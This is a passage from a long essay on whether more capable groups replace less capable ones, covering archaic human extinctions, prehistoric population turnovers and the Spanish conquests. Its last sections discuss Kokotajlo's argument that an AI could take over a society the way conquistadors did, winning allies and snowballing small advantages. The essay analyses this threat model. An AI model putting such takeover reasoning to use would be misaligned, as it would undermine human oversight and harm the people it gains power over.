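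Geneticists disagree about when the mixing happened. One estimate is 54,000 to 44,000 years ago, while *Refining models of archaic admixture in Eurasia with ArchaicSeeker 2.0* (2021) gives 64,000 to 62,000 years ago for a single wave into the ancestors of Papuans. *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* (2021) points instead to several episodes, because the Denisovan segments in living people are diverse.

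Until recently, researchers had hardly any Denisovan bones to compare with the genetic evidence. They are now identifying more, mostly because they can use ancient proteins where DNA has not survived. Live Science's *Enigmatic Denisovans lived by cave in what is now China* (2026) describes finds from Bianfu Cave in Yunnan, where Denisovans hunted and butchered large animals. The excavators recovered nearly 1,400 stone artefacts, and proteins linked two teeth and three bones to Denisovans. One of the bones is part of a forearm. The only Denisovan remains previously known from below the neck were a finger bone and a piece of rib. *Denisovan Fossils Identified* (Saraceni, 2026) reports a skull fragment and a jaw fragment.

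The Bianfu toolmakers worked quickly with local stone, and their tools were less sophisticated than those of Neanderthals at the time. This evidence isn't enough to code the Denisovans as the less capable group, because the fossils are between 167,000 and 134,000 years old and predate the known interbreeding by at least 70,000 years. We can learn little from them about what Denisovans could do when modern humans arrived, and even less about how the Denisovans died out.

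Even when the Denisovans disappeared is uncertain. Live Science puts it at around 30,000 years ago, whereas *The archaeology of climate change* (2025) puts the disappearance of both Denisovans and Neanderthals at around 47,000 years ago. The latest dated Denisovan bone, a rib from the northeastern Tibetan Plateau, is 48,000 to 32,000 years old, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If the later date is right, Denisovans survived for more than 10,000 years after interbreeding with modern humans, but if the earlier one is, they might have disappeared within a few thousand years, or even a few generations.

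### The drying of Flores

*Homo floresiensis* was a small-brained human about a metre tall, nicknamed the "hobbit". *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* (2024) estimates that its ancestors reached Flores between 1.27 and 1 million years ago, probably by accident, and shrank within about 300,000 years. Their body size then changed little for a very long time.

Flores is one of the few places where archaeologists can compare the capabilities of two human species without inferring them from which one survived. In *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities*, Veatch, Alamsyah and colleagues (2026) examined over 10,000 animal bones and teeth from Liang Bua, the cave where *Homo floresiensis* was discovered. They fed a goat carcass to a Komodo dragon at Zoo Atlanta to learn what its tooth marks look like, then searched for similar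 marks on the bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct dwarf relative of the elephant. Komodo dragons had probably eaten first, leaving the poorer cuts for *H. floresiensis* to scavenge.

If *H. floresiensis* and modern humans met on Flores, modern humans were very probably the more capable group. Modern humans used fire at the cave from about 46,000 years ago. About 20 per cent of the 2,430 rodent remains from layers they left within the last 11,000 years were burned, compared with none of the 4,240 from *H. floresiensis* layers.

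But there is no evidence that they met. The last *H. floresiensis* layers at Liang Bua end about 50,000 years ago, roughly 4,000 years before the first sign of modern humans there. The University of Wollongong's *Severe drought linked to the decline of the hobbits 61,000 years ago* (2025) describes how Michael Gagan and colleagues reconstructed past rainfall from the chemistry of a stalagmite in a nearby cave. The climate began to dry about 76,000 years ago, and severe summer drought set in between 61,000 and 55,000 years ago. Summer rainfall fell to about half of today's level, and the *Stegodon* population declined steeply.

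Archaeology Magazine's *Drought May Have Triggered “Hobbit” Extinction* reports that annual rainfall on Flores fell from more than 60 inches (about 1,500 millimetres) at the start of the drying to 40 inches (about 1,000 millimetres) by 61,000 years ago. A volcano then erupted about 50,000 years ago and covered the island in debris.

Drought, the loss of a major food source and an eruption are enough to explain why *H. floresiensis* left Liang Bua, but not fully why it vanished from an island of some 14,000 square kilometres after a million years that must have included other droughts and eruptions. Gagan suggested that the hobbits may have met modern humans elsewhere on the island while searching for water and prey, which is reasonable but so far speculation.

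### Climate as a general explanation

The most ambitious attempt to explain these extinctions together is by Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues (2020), in *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change*. They collected 2,754 age estimates from 759 localities and assigned the sites to six species. They used a climate model to estimate seasonal extremes of temperature and rainfall, as well as plant growth, at 1,000-year intervals. They then divided each species' history into periods and compared the climates it occupied in each period with all the climates it ever occupied.

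Their measure of overlap, Schoener's *D*, is 1 − ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|, where *pᵢ* is the share of the species' presence in climate type *i* during one period and *qᵢ* is the same share over its whole existence. A value of 1 means the two distributions are identical. Suppose a species' presence over its whole existence was split equally among hot, mild and cold climates, but in one period it lived only in hot ones. Its *D* for that period would be 1 − ½ (⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓), or one third.

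*D* dropped sharply in the last period for *H. erectus*, Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier species and possible ancestor of both Neanderthals and modern humans. It did not drop for *H. sapiens*, or for two early African species that probably evolved into later ones. A competitor could produce the same pattern by driving a species into a corner of its range, so Raia and colleagues also measured the area enclosed by each species' outermost sites. This area had not shrunk significantly for *H. heidelbergensis* or Neanderthals, and it was already small before the last period for *H. erectus*. They concluded that climate change was the main factor in the extinctions, and that competition with modern humans probably contributed only in the case of Neanderthals.

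The strongest evidence in Raia and colleagues' study against the popular claim that modern humans drove out these species is the fossil dates, which don't depend on the climate model. The last securely dated *H. erectus* fossils, from Java, are about 112,000 years old, and modern humans reached the region about 60,000 years ago. The youngest *H. heidelbergensis* sites are at least 50,000 years older than the first *H. sapiens* fossil outside Africa. Both species had therefore gone before modern humans could have driven them out.

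The case for climate as the cause is weaker. For *H. erectus* and *H. heidelbergensis*, the "last period" lasts around 100,000 years, long enough for an entire cycle of ice ages and warm spells. Raia and colleagues stress that *H. erectus* died out during the coldest glacial period it had faced, but the last fossils date from near the beginning of that period, long before its coldest phase about 20,000 years ago. The area test would also miss a population that had thinned out into scattered pockets, because a line drawn around the outermost sites encloses all the land in between. Raia and colleagues excluded Denisovans, *H. floresiensis*, *H. luzonensis* and *H. naledi* because their fossils were too few or too local, so the study covers only *H. erectus* of the five groups in the table.

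It also depends on knowing which species each fossil belongs to. Raia and colleagues used the Dali skull from China as evidence that *H. heidelbergensis* survived late. *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping* (Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues, 2025) predicted Denisovan anatomy from DNA and found that Dali was among the three best-matching skulls. Another was the Harbin skull, also from China and at least 146,000 years old. According to Science News' *‘Dragon Man’ skull may be the first from an enigmatic human cousin*, researchers first declared it a new species, *Homo longi*, but two later studies of its proteins and DNA identified it as Denisovan. If Dali is also Denisovan, researchers will need to redate the end of *H. heidelbergensis* in Asia, and may need to explain it differently.

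*The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) found that the area with a suitable climate was about as small when Neanderthals disappeared as it had been around 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago. Anyone who attributes the extinction to climate alone also has to explain why Neanderthals survived the three earlier low points but not the last. The study suggests that the arrival of *H. sapiens* may have made the difference.

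*Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (2024) tested whether the extinction rate depended on how many species were alive at once. If competition were the main cause, extinctions should have been more common when more species were competing. Hominins as a whole showed no such pattern, which fits a larger role for climate. Within *Homo*, the extinction rate fell as the number of species rose. The study does not determine whether newer species repeatedly replaced older ones or bursts of climate change produced the pattern.

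The timing of the extinctions is the best reason to still suspect modern humans. Neanderthals, Denisovans and *H. floresiensis* lived thousands of kilometres apart, in very different climates, and the last traces of all three date from roughly 50,000 to 30,000 years ago, as modern humans were spreading through Eurasia and the islands of Southeast Asia. The climate did not deteriorate everywhere at once. *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue* (2025) reports that Sulawesi, an island north of Flores, was very wet from about 58,000 to 30,000 years ago. People there changed how they used the Leang Bulu Bettue site, apparently for reasons other than climate. One group may have replaced another, although a change in activities can't prove it.

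The timing suggests that modern humans contributed to some of these extinctions, but it does not prove it. *The archaeology of climate change* places the spread of modern humans across Eurasia at the end of an abrupt cold event, so the cold could have weakened the resident populations and made it easier for modern humans to move in. Climate is a better explanation for the extinction of *H. erectus* than modern humans, who apparently arrived some 50,000 years too late. It would not be surprising if modern humans had contributed to the extinction of Denisovans and *H. floresiensis*, but nobody has shown that they did.

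### How much the fossils can miss

Even the 50,000-year gap is less certain than it looks. The last known fossil of a species almost never comes from its last member, because a dwindling population leaves few bones and most of those decay. A species' earliest known fossil in a region is almost always younger than its first arrival there. Both errors make an overlap between two species look shorter than it was, or hide it altogether.

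A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for *H. erectus*. Suppose the species existed for 1.8 million years and survived until 60,000 years ago, when modern humans arrived. If *n* finds are scattered at random over that time, the chance that none of them dates from the last 52,000 years is (1 − 52,000 / 1,800,000)ⁿ. That is about 17 per cent for the 61 finds that Raia and colleagues confidently assigned to *H. erectus*, and about 5 per cent for their more generous count of 104. In fact, Raia and colleagues note, finds become rarer towards the end of a species' existence, which makes a late survival easier to miss. The fossils therefore make an overlap with modern humans less likely, but they don't rule it out.

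The problem is worse for the other groups. In Laos, a Denisovan from Cobra Cave is 164,000 to 131,000 years old and a modern human from Tam Pà Ling is 46,000 to 43,000 years old, according to *Palaeoenvironments and hominin evolutionary dynamics in southeast Asia* (2023). At least 85,000 years separate the two individuals, and Denisovans might have vanished at any point in that gap or after it. The Tibetan rib's date has a range of 16,000 years, about three times the longest estimate of how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe. On Flores, the 4,000-year gap between the two species is based on a single cave, Liang Bua, and new finds could close it.

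The DNA record is also patchy. *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* (2025) reports human DNA in 13 per cent of the 437 sediment samples from one chamber, compared with 30 per cent in the other two. Some of that chamber's sediment is acidic, and acid destroys DNA. Heat also destroys it, so the genetic record is poorest in the tropics, where *H. floresiensis* and *H. luzonensis* lived and where Denisovan ancestry is highest today.

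### When modern humans failed

Modern humans also lost ground several times. They were in the Levant by about 180,000 years ago, and their skeletons from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, date to roughly 120,000 to 90,000 years ago. By about 60,000 years ago, the region's human fossils are Neanderthal. Modern humans had returned by about 55,000 years ago, and this time their descendants spread across the world.

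Nobody knows whether Neanderthals pushed out the early modern human migrants or moved into land that a drier, colder climate had already emptied. The Altai Neanderthal mentioned earlier carried some ancestry from these migrants, so in that instance Neanderthals partly absorbed modern humans.

Europe has similar cases:

- At Apidima in southern Greece, one partial skull may belong to a modern human who lived about 210,000 years ago. A Neanderthal skull from the same cave is some 40,000 years younger. Not everyone accepts the identification of the older one.
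- At Mandrin in southern France, a child's tooth and a distinctive set of small stone points suggest that modern humans stayed briefly about 54,000 years ago. Neanderthals then used the rock shelter again for thousands of years.
- People who lived around 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in the Czech Republic belonged to one small population, which has no detectable descendants today.
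- A man who died about 40,000 years ago at Oase in Romania had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. His group contributed little or nothing to later Europeans.

The last two groups disappeared even though they belonged to the species that eventually prevailed. They may have lost out to other modern humans rather than to Neanderthals, or simply died out.

*H. sapiens* needed more than 100,000 years and several attempts to settle permanently in the regions next to Africa, which is hard to explain if the species had a fixed advantage in capability. Either something changed during that time or the outcome depended heavily on luck. The change may have been biological, since modern human braincases kept becoming rounder until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. It could also have been larger populations, wider social networks or a milder climate, none of which requires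 a change in the brain.

With enough attempts, luck could also have been enough, as it was in Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model. If each arrival has a probability *p* of leading to permanent settlement, the chance that at least one of *n* independent arrivals succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5 per cent per arrival, the chance that at least one of 30 arrivals succeeds is 79 per cent.

The early migrants may not count against the rule, because they may not yet have been the more capable group. In the Levant, the two groups' tools were much alike even just before the final replacement. But showing this would require evidence, other than the fact that they lost, that the migrants were less capable at the time, and there is little of it.

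The failures also make the base rate depend on whether we count species or arrivals. Neanderthals and modern humans are a single case when counted by species, and the newcomers won it, but counting each arrival separately adds several groups of newcomers who disappeared.

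## Farmers, herders and Arctic peoples: replacements before the modern era

Groups of modern humans have also replaced one another, and the evidence for the last 10,000 years is much better than for any extinct human species. Geneticists often know how much of a population changed and roughly when, but seldom how it happened.

### What a 90 per cent turnover means

Geneticists use ancient DNA to measure replacement as a share of ancestry. Suppose a genetic variant has a frequency of 80 per cent among early farmers and 20 per cent among foragers, people who live by hunting, gathering and fishing. If its frequency in a later group is 35 per cent, farmers contributed a quarter of that group's ancestry, because 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35. Because the frequency of any single variant can drift by chance, geneticists combine hundreds of thousands of them. They also test whether any mixture of the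 proposed ancestors fits the data, and reject the model if none does.

A turnover of 90 per cent means that nine tenths of the later group's ancestry came from newcomers, not that newcomers killed nine tenths of the locals. In a valley with 100 families, invaders might kill 90 of them and take over the farms. An epidemic might instead kill the same 90, and strangers might settle the empty land years later. Or 11 families might move in peacefully, marry among themselves and raise 32 per cent more surviving children than the locals in every generation, making up about 90 per cent of the population after 16 generations, or 400 years. Geneticists would find the same turnover in all three cases. To tell them apart, archaeologists need wounds, traces of disease or closely dated skeletons from the years of the change, and these are often missing.

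### Farmers from Anatolia

Between about 6500 and 4000 BC, descendants of farmers from western Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, spread across Europe and mixed with the foragers they met. Ancestry changed by 70 to 100 per cent in most regions, according to *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026). The farmers' advantage is unusually easy to establish without looking at who won, because farming usually supports denser populations and larger settlements than foraging.

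That advantage did not hold everywhere. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow in Stone Age Central and Eastern Europe* (2023) found that the population around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine stayed continuous for 4,000 years, until the end of the Neolithic, the period of early farming. In Denmark, farming arrived more than a millennium later than in central Europe.

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) covers people who lived in Denmark over 7,300 years. The foragers' ancestry hardly changed from about 8500 to 3900 BC, although their tools did. The paper gives several possible reasons why farmers stopped short of Denmark for so long. The rich coast may have fed too many foragers for farmers to displace, and those foragers may have been used to armed conflict. A change in climate may later have made farming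 possible further north, but studies disagree on this.

When farmers arrived, around 3900 BC, the change was abrupt. Crops and livestock replaced seafood as the main source of protein, and the newcomers began clearing the forest. A few locals joined them. A man from a grave at Dragsholm had forager ancestry, but his diet and grave goods were those of a farmer. People with forager ancestry remained for decades, and perhaps centuries, after the farmers arrived.

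The Danish farmers had 10 to 35 per cent forager ancestry, most of it from foragers whom their ancestors had met before reaching Denmark. Local foragers contributed less than about 10 per cent, and only to some individuals, mostly after 3450 BC. This late increase probably came from surviving foragers who had children with farmers many generations after first contact. Geneticists have found similar late mixing in Spain, central Europe and the Danube gorges. Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, identified a woman in a farmers' tomb in Sweden who was probably the child of a farmer and a forager. She lived around 3000 BC, about 1,000 years after farming began in the region.

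### The Rhine-Meuse wetlands

Foragers fared much better in the deltas and river valleys of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Olalde and colleagues analysed 112 people who lived there between 8500 and 1700 BC. Foragers still accounted for about half of the population's ancestry some 3,000 years after their share had fallen well below half in most of Europe.

Farmers had settled the fertile soils just south of the wetlands by about 5500 BC. The wetland people eventually took up some farming but kept hunting, gathering and fishing, because the wetlands were rich in wild food and poorly suited to the newcomers' full farming system.

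Some farmers did join them, and most of those were women. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 men Olalde and colleagues examined from the earlier part of the Neolithic had lineages typical of foragers. Among the maternal lineages, 50 of 71 came from farmers. Farmer ancestry was also higher on the X chromosome, of which women have two copies and men one. The women may have brought knowledge of farming with them. Their genes can't show whether they came by choice.

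The wetland communities also resisted the next expansion for a while. In much of Europe, Corded Ware pottery arrived with migrants whose ancestors had been herders on the steppe, the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas. People in the western Netherlands adopted the pottery, but of three individuals from their settlements, one had no steppe ancestry and the other two got only 12 to 16 per cent of their ancestry from Corded Ware groups.

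The wetland population's resistance ended after about 2500 BC. People who used Bell Beaker pottery, a newer style, drew 82 to 87 per cent of their ancestry from outside the area and the rest from the wetland population. They then spread across northwestern Europe, taking some of the foragers' ancestry with them.

### Herders from the steppe

Steppe ancestry had reached Denmark by about 2650 BC, and perhaps two centuries earlier in the west, where few skeletons survive. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that it made up 60 to 85 per cent of the ancestry of later Danes, while the local farmers contributed 3 to 18 per cent. The farmers who had replaced the Danish foragers were therefore themselves replaced after 876 to 1,100 years, or fewer than 50 generations.

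The migrants' advantage is less clear. They cleared land for permanent pasture, but chemical traces in the bones show no obvious change in diet, so they did not bring a large increase in food production like the one farming brought. Allentoft and colleagues mention archaeological evidence that the period was violent. They also think disease and population decline may have weakened the farmers before the migrants arrived.

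Britain had an even larger turnover. *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (2018) estimated that newcomers replaced roughly 90 per cent of the gene pool. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, give its estimate as 93 per cent. Olalde and colleagues have since traced about 92 per cent of Early Bronze Age ancestry in Britain to the Bell Beaker population of the lower Rhine and Meuse. The earlier British farmers contributed at most 8 per cent, and possibly nothing.

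Armit and Reich, who both worked on the 2018 study, proposed two histories that fit this result. In one, migrants brought Beaker pottery and steppe ancestry together between about 2450 and 2100 BC, or faster. In the other, people with steppe ancestry arrived gradually from perhaps 2700 to 2000 BC, and the pottery spread separately. To grow from 10 to 90 per cent of the population only by having more surviving children, the migrants would have needed an advantage of about 37 per cent per generation over 350 years, or 17 per cent over 700 years. Continued immigration or a shrinking local population would lower both figures.

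Skeletons from the centuries just before Beaker pottery appeared could show which of the two histories is right, but people in Britain then mostly cremated their dead, which destroys DNA. Cremation might also hide locals who survived for centuries afterwards. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* (2026) dates the turnover in southwestern England to some time between 3100 and 2550 BC. Taken at face value, this puts the newcomers there a century before the usual date for Beaker pottery, which favours the slower history. But the sample is only 30 individuals spread over about 2,700 years, too few to settle the question.

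The evidence for conquest in Britain is weak. Armit and Reich found no mass graves, battle sites or increase in violent injuries from the period. Farming had declined sharply from about 3350 BC, and people grew very little grain between 2900 and 2450 BC, so the migrants may have found much of the land empty. Both men and women came in substantial numbers. Y chromosomes changed almost completely across most of the island, but *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* (2022) found that male lineages from the Neolithic persisted in Orkney even though newcomers replaced most of the population. If invading men had killed and replaced the local men, one would expect those lineages to have disappeared.

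### Plague and empty land

The decline extended beyond Britain to much of northern Europe, where the number of dated human remains falls between about 3350 and 2950 BC and people stopped building large stone tombs. Some researchers blame exhausted soils, and others blame plague.

The best evidence for plague comes from the study of Scandinavian tombs by Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues, who found the plague bacterium in 18 of 108 people, or 17 per cent. At Frälsegården in western Sweden, 13 of 47 farmers had it, infected in three separate events over about 120 years. The true rate may have been higher, because a test of known plague victims detected the bacterium in only 37 per cent of teeth and 5.7 per cent of bones.

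It is much harder to tell how many of the infected died of plague. One strain at Frälsegården appears to have caused a deadly outbreak, since it infected an exceptionally high share of the last two generations in one branch of a family. But survivors buried the dead, and the ages at death don't suggest a catastrophe. The bacterium also lacked a gene that it needs to spread efficiently through fleas. Later strains without that gene circulated in Eurasia for more than 2,000 years with no marked effect on population sizes.

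*Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the case that early plague could kill. It reports plague in 18 of 46 foragers from four cemeteries in Siberia. The victims of the first outbreak died within a single generation, and children aged 8 to 11 suffered especially badly. These strains split off earlier than the Swedish ones, so the two may not have been equally deadly.

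The Siberian finding also makes it harder to use plague to explain who replaced whom. If plague killed foragers who lived in small, mobile groups, epidemics did not require dense farming villages. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (2025) reports early cases from western Russia, central Asia and Siberia, and *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers* (2026) found plague in three people of different periods and cultures on the Baltic island of Gotland. A disease that strikes everyone gives no side an advantage unless one of them resists it better, as Europeans did with several diseases in the Americas. Nobody has shown that the steppe herders resisted plague better than the farmers, though it could still have helped them by reducing the farming population before they arrived.

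Evidence from a tomb at Bury, 50 kilometres north of Paris, suggests that empty land could have mattered more than any difference between the groups. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues sequenced 132 genomes from the tomb's two periods of use (*Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline*, 2026). The first period ended by about 3000 BC, and the second began after a gap. They found no relatives across the gap. More than 80 per cent of the later group's ancestry resembled that of farmers in Iberia, and simulations ruled out complete continuity with the earlier group. Only 4 per cent of the earlier group tested positive for plague, but forest grew back in the region between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it does when people abandon their fields.

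Both groups at Bury were farmers, and neither had an obvious technological advantage. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues suggest that population decline left room for neighbours to expand, and that the steppe migrations may have been another response to the same decline. If they are right, the herders may have succeeded largely because they arrived after populations had fallen.

### The Dorset, the Thule and the Norse

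The Dorset people of Arctic Canada and Greenland belonged to the Paleo-Inuit, whose ancestors had migrated from Siberia around 4000 BC. According to *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* (2026), the Paleo-Inuit remained genetically continuous for more than 4,000 years, until the Thule, the ancestors of today's Inuit, replaced them between about AD 800 and 1250. The Thule, who had spread east from northern Alaska, were better equipped for hunting and travel. They hunted whales from large skin boats and travelled by dog sled, while the Dorset relied more on seals and walrus and seem to have had neither dog sleds nor bows.

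Most genetic studies conclude that the Thule replaced the Dorset without mixing with them, according to *Bidirectional dispersals during the peopling of the North American Arctic*, although some researchers dispute this. A maternal lineage that was common among the Dorset is absent from the Thule and later Inuit. *Uncovering the Genetic History of the Present-Day Greenlandic Population* found no evidence of Dorset ancestry in East Greenland, where earlier researchers had suspected it. If the Dorset left no descendants, theirs is the clearest extinction among the cases so far that involve only modern humans.

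It is less certain that the Thule caused the Dorset's disappearance. Thule hunters used harpoon heads in Dorset styles, which might suggest that the two groups met, but the Thule could have copied harpoons found at abandoned camps. If the Dorset had already gone when the Thule arrived, the Thule did not displace them.

The Norse in Greenland appear to contradict the general rule. Settlers from Iceland founded farms in the southwest of the island in the late tenth century, before the Thule arrived. They were well ahead of the Thule on a list of technologies, with iron tools, cattle, sheep and ships, and they sold walrus ivory to Europe. Yet by the middle of the fifteenth century their settlements were empty, while the Thule remained.

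But the list is misleading, because much of what was on it depended on conditions that were unreliable in Greenland. The Norse imported iron and good timber, and their livestock needed enough summer hay to last the winter. The Thule made most of what they needed from the animals they hunted, and could catch seals through the winter ice. As the climate cooled and trade with Europe weakened, the Thule way of life was probably safer.

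Thule methods had already supported people along thousands of kilometres of Arctic coast before the Thule met the Norse, so the evidence that those methods suited the Arctic does not depend on which group stayed in Greenland.

The Norse did not merge into the Inuit population either. The study of present-day Greenlanders found no more European ancestry in the southern villages, near the largest Norse settlement, than in Qaanaaq in the far north. Everyone with more than 5 per cent European ancestry had it in long unbroken stretches of DNA, which indicate recent mixing because each generation breaks such stretches up. We cannot tell from this whether the last Norse Greenlanders died there or left by ship. Common explanations for the end of the settlements include cooling, isolation and the decline of the ivory trade. Fighting with the Thule may have contributed, but there is little evidence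 that it was decisive.

### The five questions

| Arrival | Who was more capable? | What happened to the earlier group? | By what mechanism? | How long did it take? | Did capability cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatolian farmers among European foragers | Farmers on good soil; unclear in wetlands and on rich coasts | Mostly absorption | Settlement, faster population growth and intermarriage, in unknown proportions | About 2,500 years across Europe, but much less in any one place | Probably, where the land suited farming |
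| People with steppe ancestry among the farmers of Denmark and Britain | Unclear | Mostly absorption, with little local ancestry left | Unknown; the farmers' numbers had probably already fallen | At most about 700 years in Britain | Unproven |
| Southern farmers in the Paris Basin | No known difference | Full or partial replacement | Probably resettlement of thinly populated land | At most a few centuries | Probably not |
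| Thule in Dorset territory | Thule | Probably extinction | Unknown | At most a few centuries | Plausible, if the two groups met |
| Thule in Norse Greenland | Norse in metalworking and trade; Thule in living off the Arctic | Loss of all territory; some people may have left | Probably cooling and isolation | Two to three centuries | Doubtful, since the settlements might have failed anyway |

The contrast between the wetlands and the rest of Europe is the best evidence in the table that capability caused displacement. Farmers largely replaced the foragers on fertile soils, but in the nearby wetlands, where farming methods worked less well, the foragers' descendants kept their territory and took in women from farming communities. The two groups of foragers were closely related, so the land explains the difference better than anything about the people.

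The Danish coast seems to have protected its foragers in a similar way, though only for about 1,000 years. Nobody knows what changed around 3900 BC, but once farmers could settle there, the foragers lost most of their territory within a few generations.

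## European conquest overseas

Europeans who went overseas after the late fifteenth century left letters, tax lists and eyewitness accounts, so we often know who fought whom, how many soldiers they had and what happened afterwards. These accounts are biased in a way that bones are not, because most of the writers were on the winning side and many were asking their king for a reward.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes take over a much larger society, and that an AI might therefore do so without god-like powers. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean.

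### Mexico

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire, an alliance of three city-states, ruled several million people from the island city of Tenochtitlán. Cortés won over some of its enemies and subjects, entered the capital as a guest and, by his own account, took the emperor hostage. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose up and drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and returned the next year with a far larger army.

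Almost all of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan was Indigenous. Oxford University Press's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts the Spanish share at less than 1 per cent. Kokotajlo's figures of about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies give a share of 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* describes a few thousand Spaniards fighting alongside many times more Indigenous warriors.

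The Spaniards' allies decided for themselves when to fight. In late June 1521 the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards in one battle, captured 68 more, roughly a tenth of the company, and executed the captives on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allied warriors promptly went home. They came back in July, when the defenders were starving, sick with smallpox and retreating.

Tenochtitlán surrendered in August 1521, but about 1,000 Spaniards were too few to govern Mexico. According to Oxford University Press, two Indigenous city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were better placed than the Spaniards to dominate the region. The Spaniards and their allies campaigned in and around the former empire for another 26 years, and Spaniards remained a minority in their own armies.

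### Peru

Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. An epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland ahead of the Spaniards, had killed the emperor and his heir. Two surviving sons had then fought over the throne. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him prisoner. He later had Atahualpa killed and ruled through puppet emperors.

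One of the Spaniards' puppet rulers, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and besieged them in Cuzco, the imperial capital. According to HistoryNet, 196 Spaniards were inside, with some 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies. *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022) describes the Spanish cavalry as "all but invincible", but adds that the city held out until reinforcements arrived from across the Americas. Pizarro's small force could get help from other Spanish colonies.

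Manco Inca then retreated to the mountains of Vilcabamba and set up a smaller Inca state, described in *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*. He surrounded and defeated a Spanish force in 1538 and raided the road between Cuzco and Lima so often that the Spaniards built a new town to protect it. Meanwhile, the Spaniards fought among themselves. Supporters of a former partner murdered Pizarro in 1541, and rebel colonists led by one of his half-brothers killed the king's viceroy in 1546. Vilcabamba signed a treaty with Spain in 1566 and did not fall until 1572, 40 years after the ambush.

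Bones from a cemetery at Puruchuco, near Lima, suggest that local people did much of the killing in Peru too. Of 70 individuals there, only three show clear signs of death by Spanish weapons, according to NOVA's *The Producer's Story*. Many injuries in the area probably came from maces, clubs and other Inca weapons, and Current World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* suggests that Spain's Inca allies may have wielded them. But the burials date from about 1470 to 1540, so some of these people may have died before any Spaniard arrived.

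### How many people died, and when

Nobody counted the population of the Americas in 1492, and twentieth-century estimates ranged from about 8 million to more than 100 million. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, reviewed the evidence to find out whether depopulation had lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide. Pruitt (2019) gives their main figures as some 60 million people before contact and 56 million deaths, or around 90 per cent, from disease, war, slavery and other brutality. The middle half of their range for the pre-contact population runs from about 45 to 78 million.

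The estimated death rate depends heavily on the assumed starting population. If 6 million people were left in 1600, the population fell by 90 per cent from a starting figure of 60 million, 70 per cent from 20 million, or only 25 per cent from 8 million. Few researchers now defend the lowest starting estimates, and the catastrophe was undoubtedly enormous.

A single figure for two continents also hides local differences. In *European Contact with the Americas May Have Triggered Global Cooling* (2019), Dull, an outside researcher, praised the study but complained that "the detail is lost" at this scale. He wanted separate models for rainforests, grasslands and other environments. His concern was land use, but the objection applies equally here, since we can't use an average for the hemisphere to work out how many people lived in a particular valley when an army arrived.

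The timing matters even more, because the 90 per cent loss built up over roughly a century and so can't explain a siege in 1521. If the first epidemic killed 40 per cent of central Mexico's people, a figure that Matthew Barnett mentions in his dispute with Kokotajlo below the essay, the remaining population would have had to fall by five sixths in later decades for the total loss to reach 90 per cent. That would put more than half of the total loss after the capital fell.

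### Small advantages, large gains

Kokotajlo was responding to the idea that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. He argued that the Spaniards and Portuguese started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought one another along the way. Their weapons were better, but the Spaniards could still be killed. According to his later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, many of them swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good.

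He argued that equipment wasn't enough by imagining that Cortés gave all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubted that those men would have conquered Mexico. He thought they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience of invading unfamiliar societies. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

In the talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as mostly a matter of persuading people to obey. A newcomer wins a battle, gains allies, uses them to win a bigger battle and attracts more. People join whichever leader they expect others to join. If this is right, the size of the original force is a poor predictor of how far it can get, since a small advantage that wins the first few battles can grow with each one.

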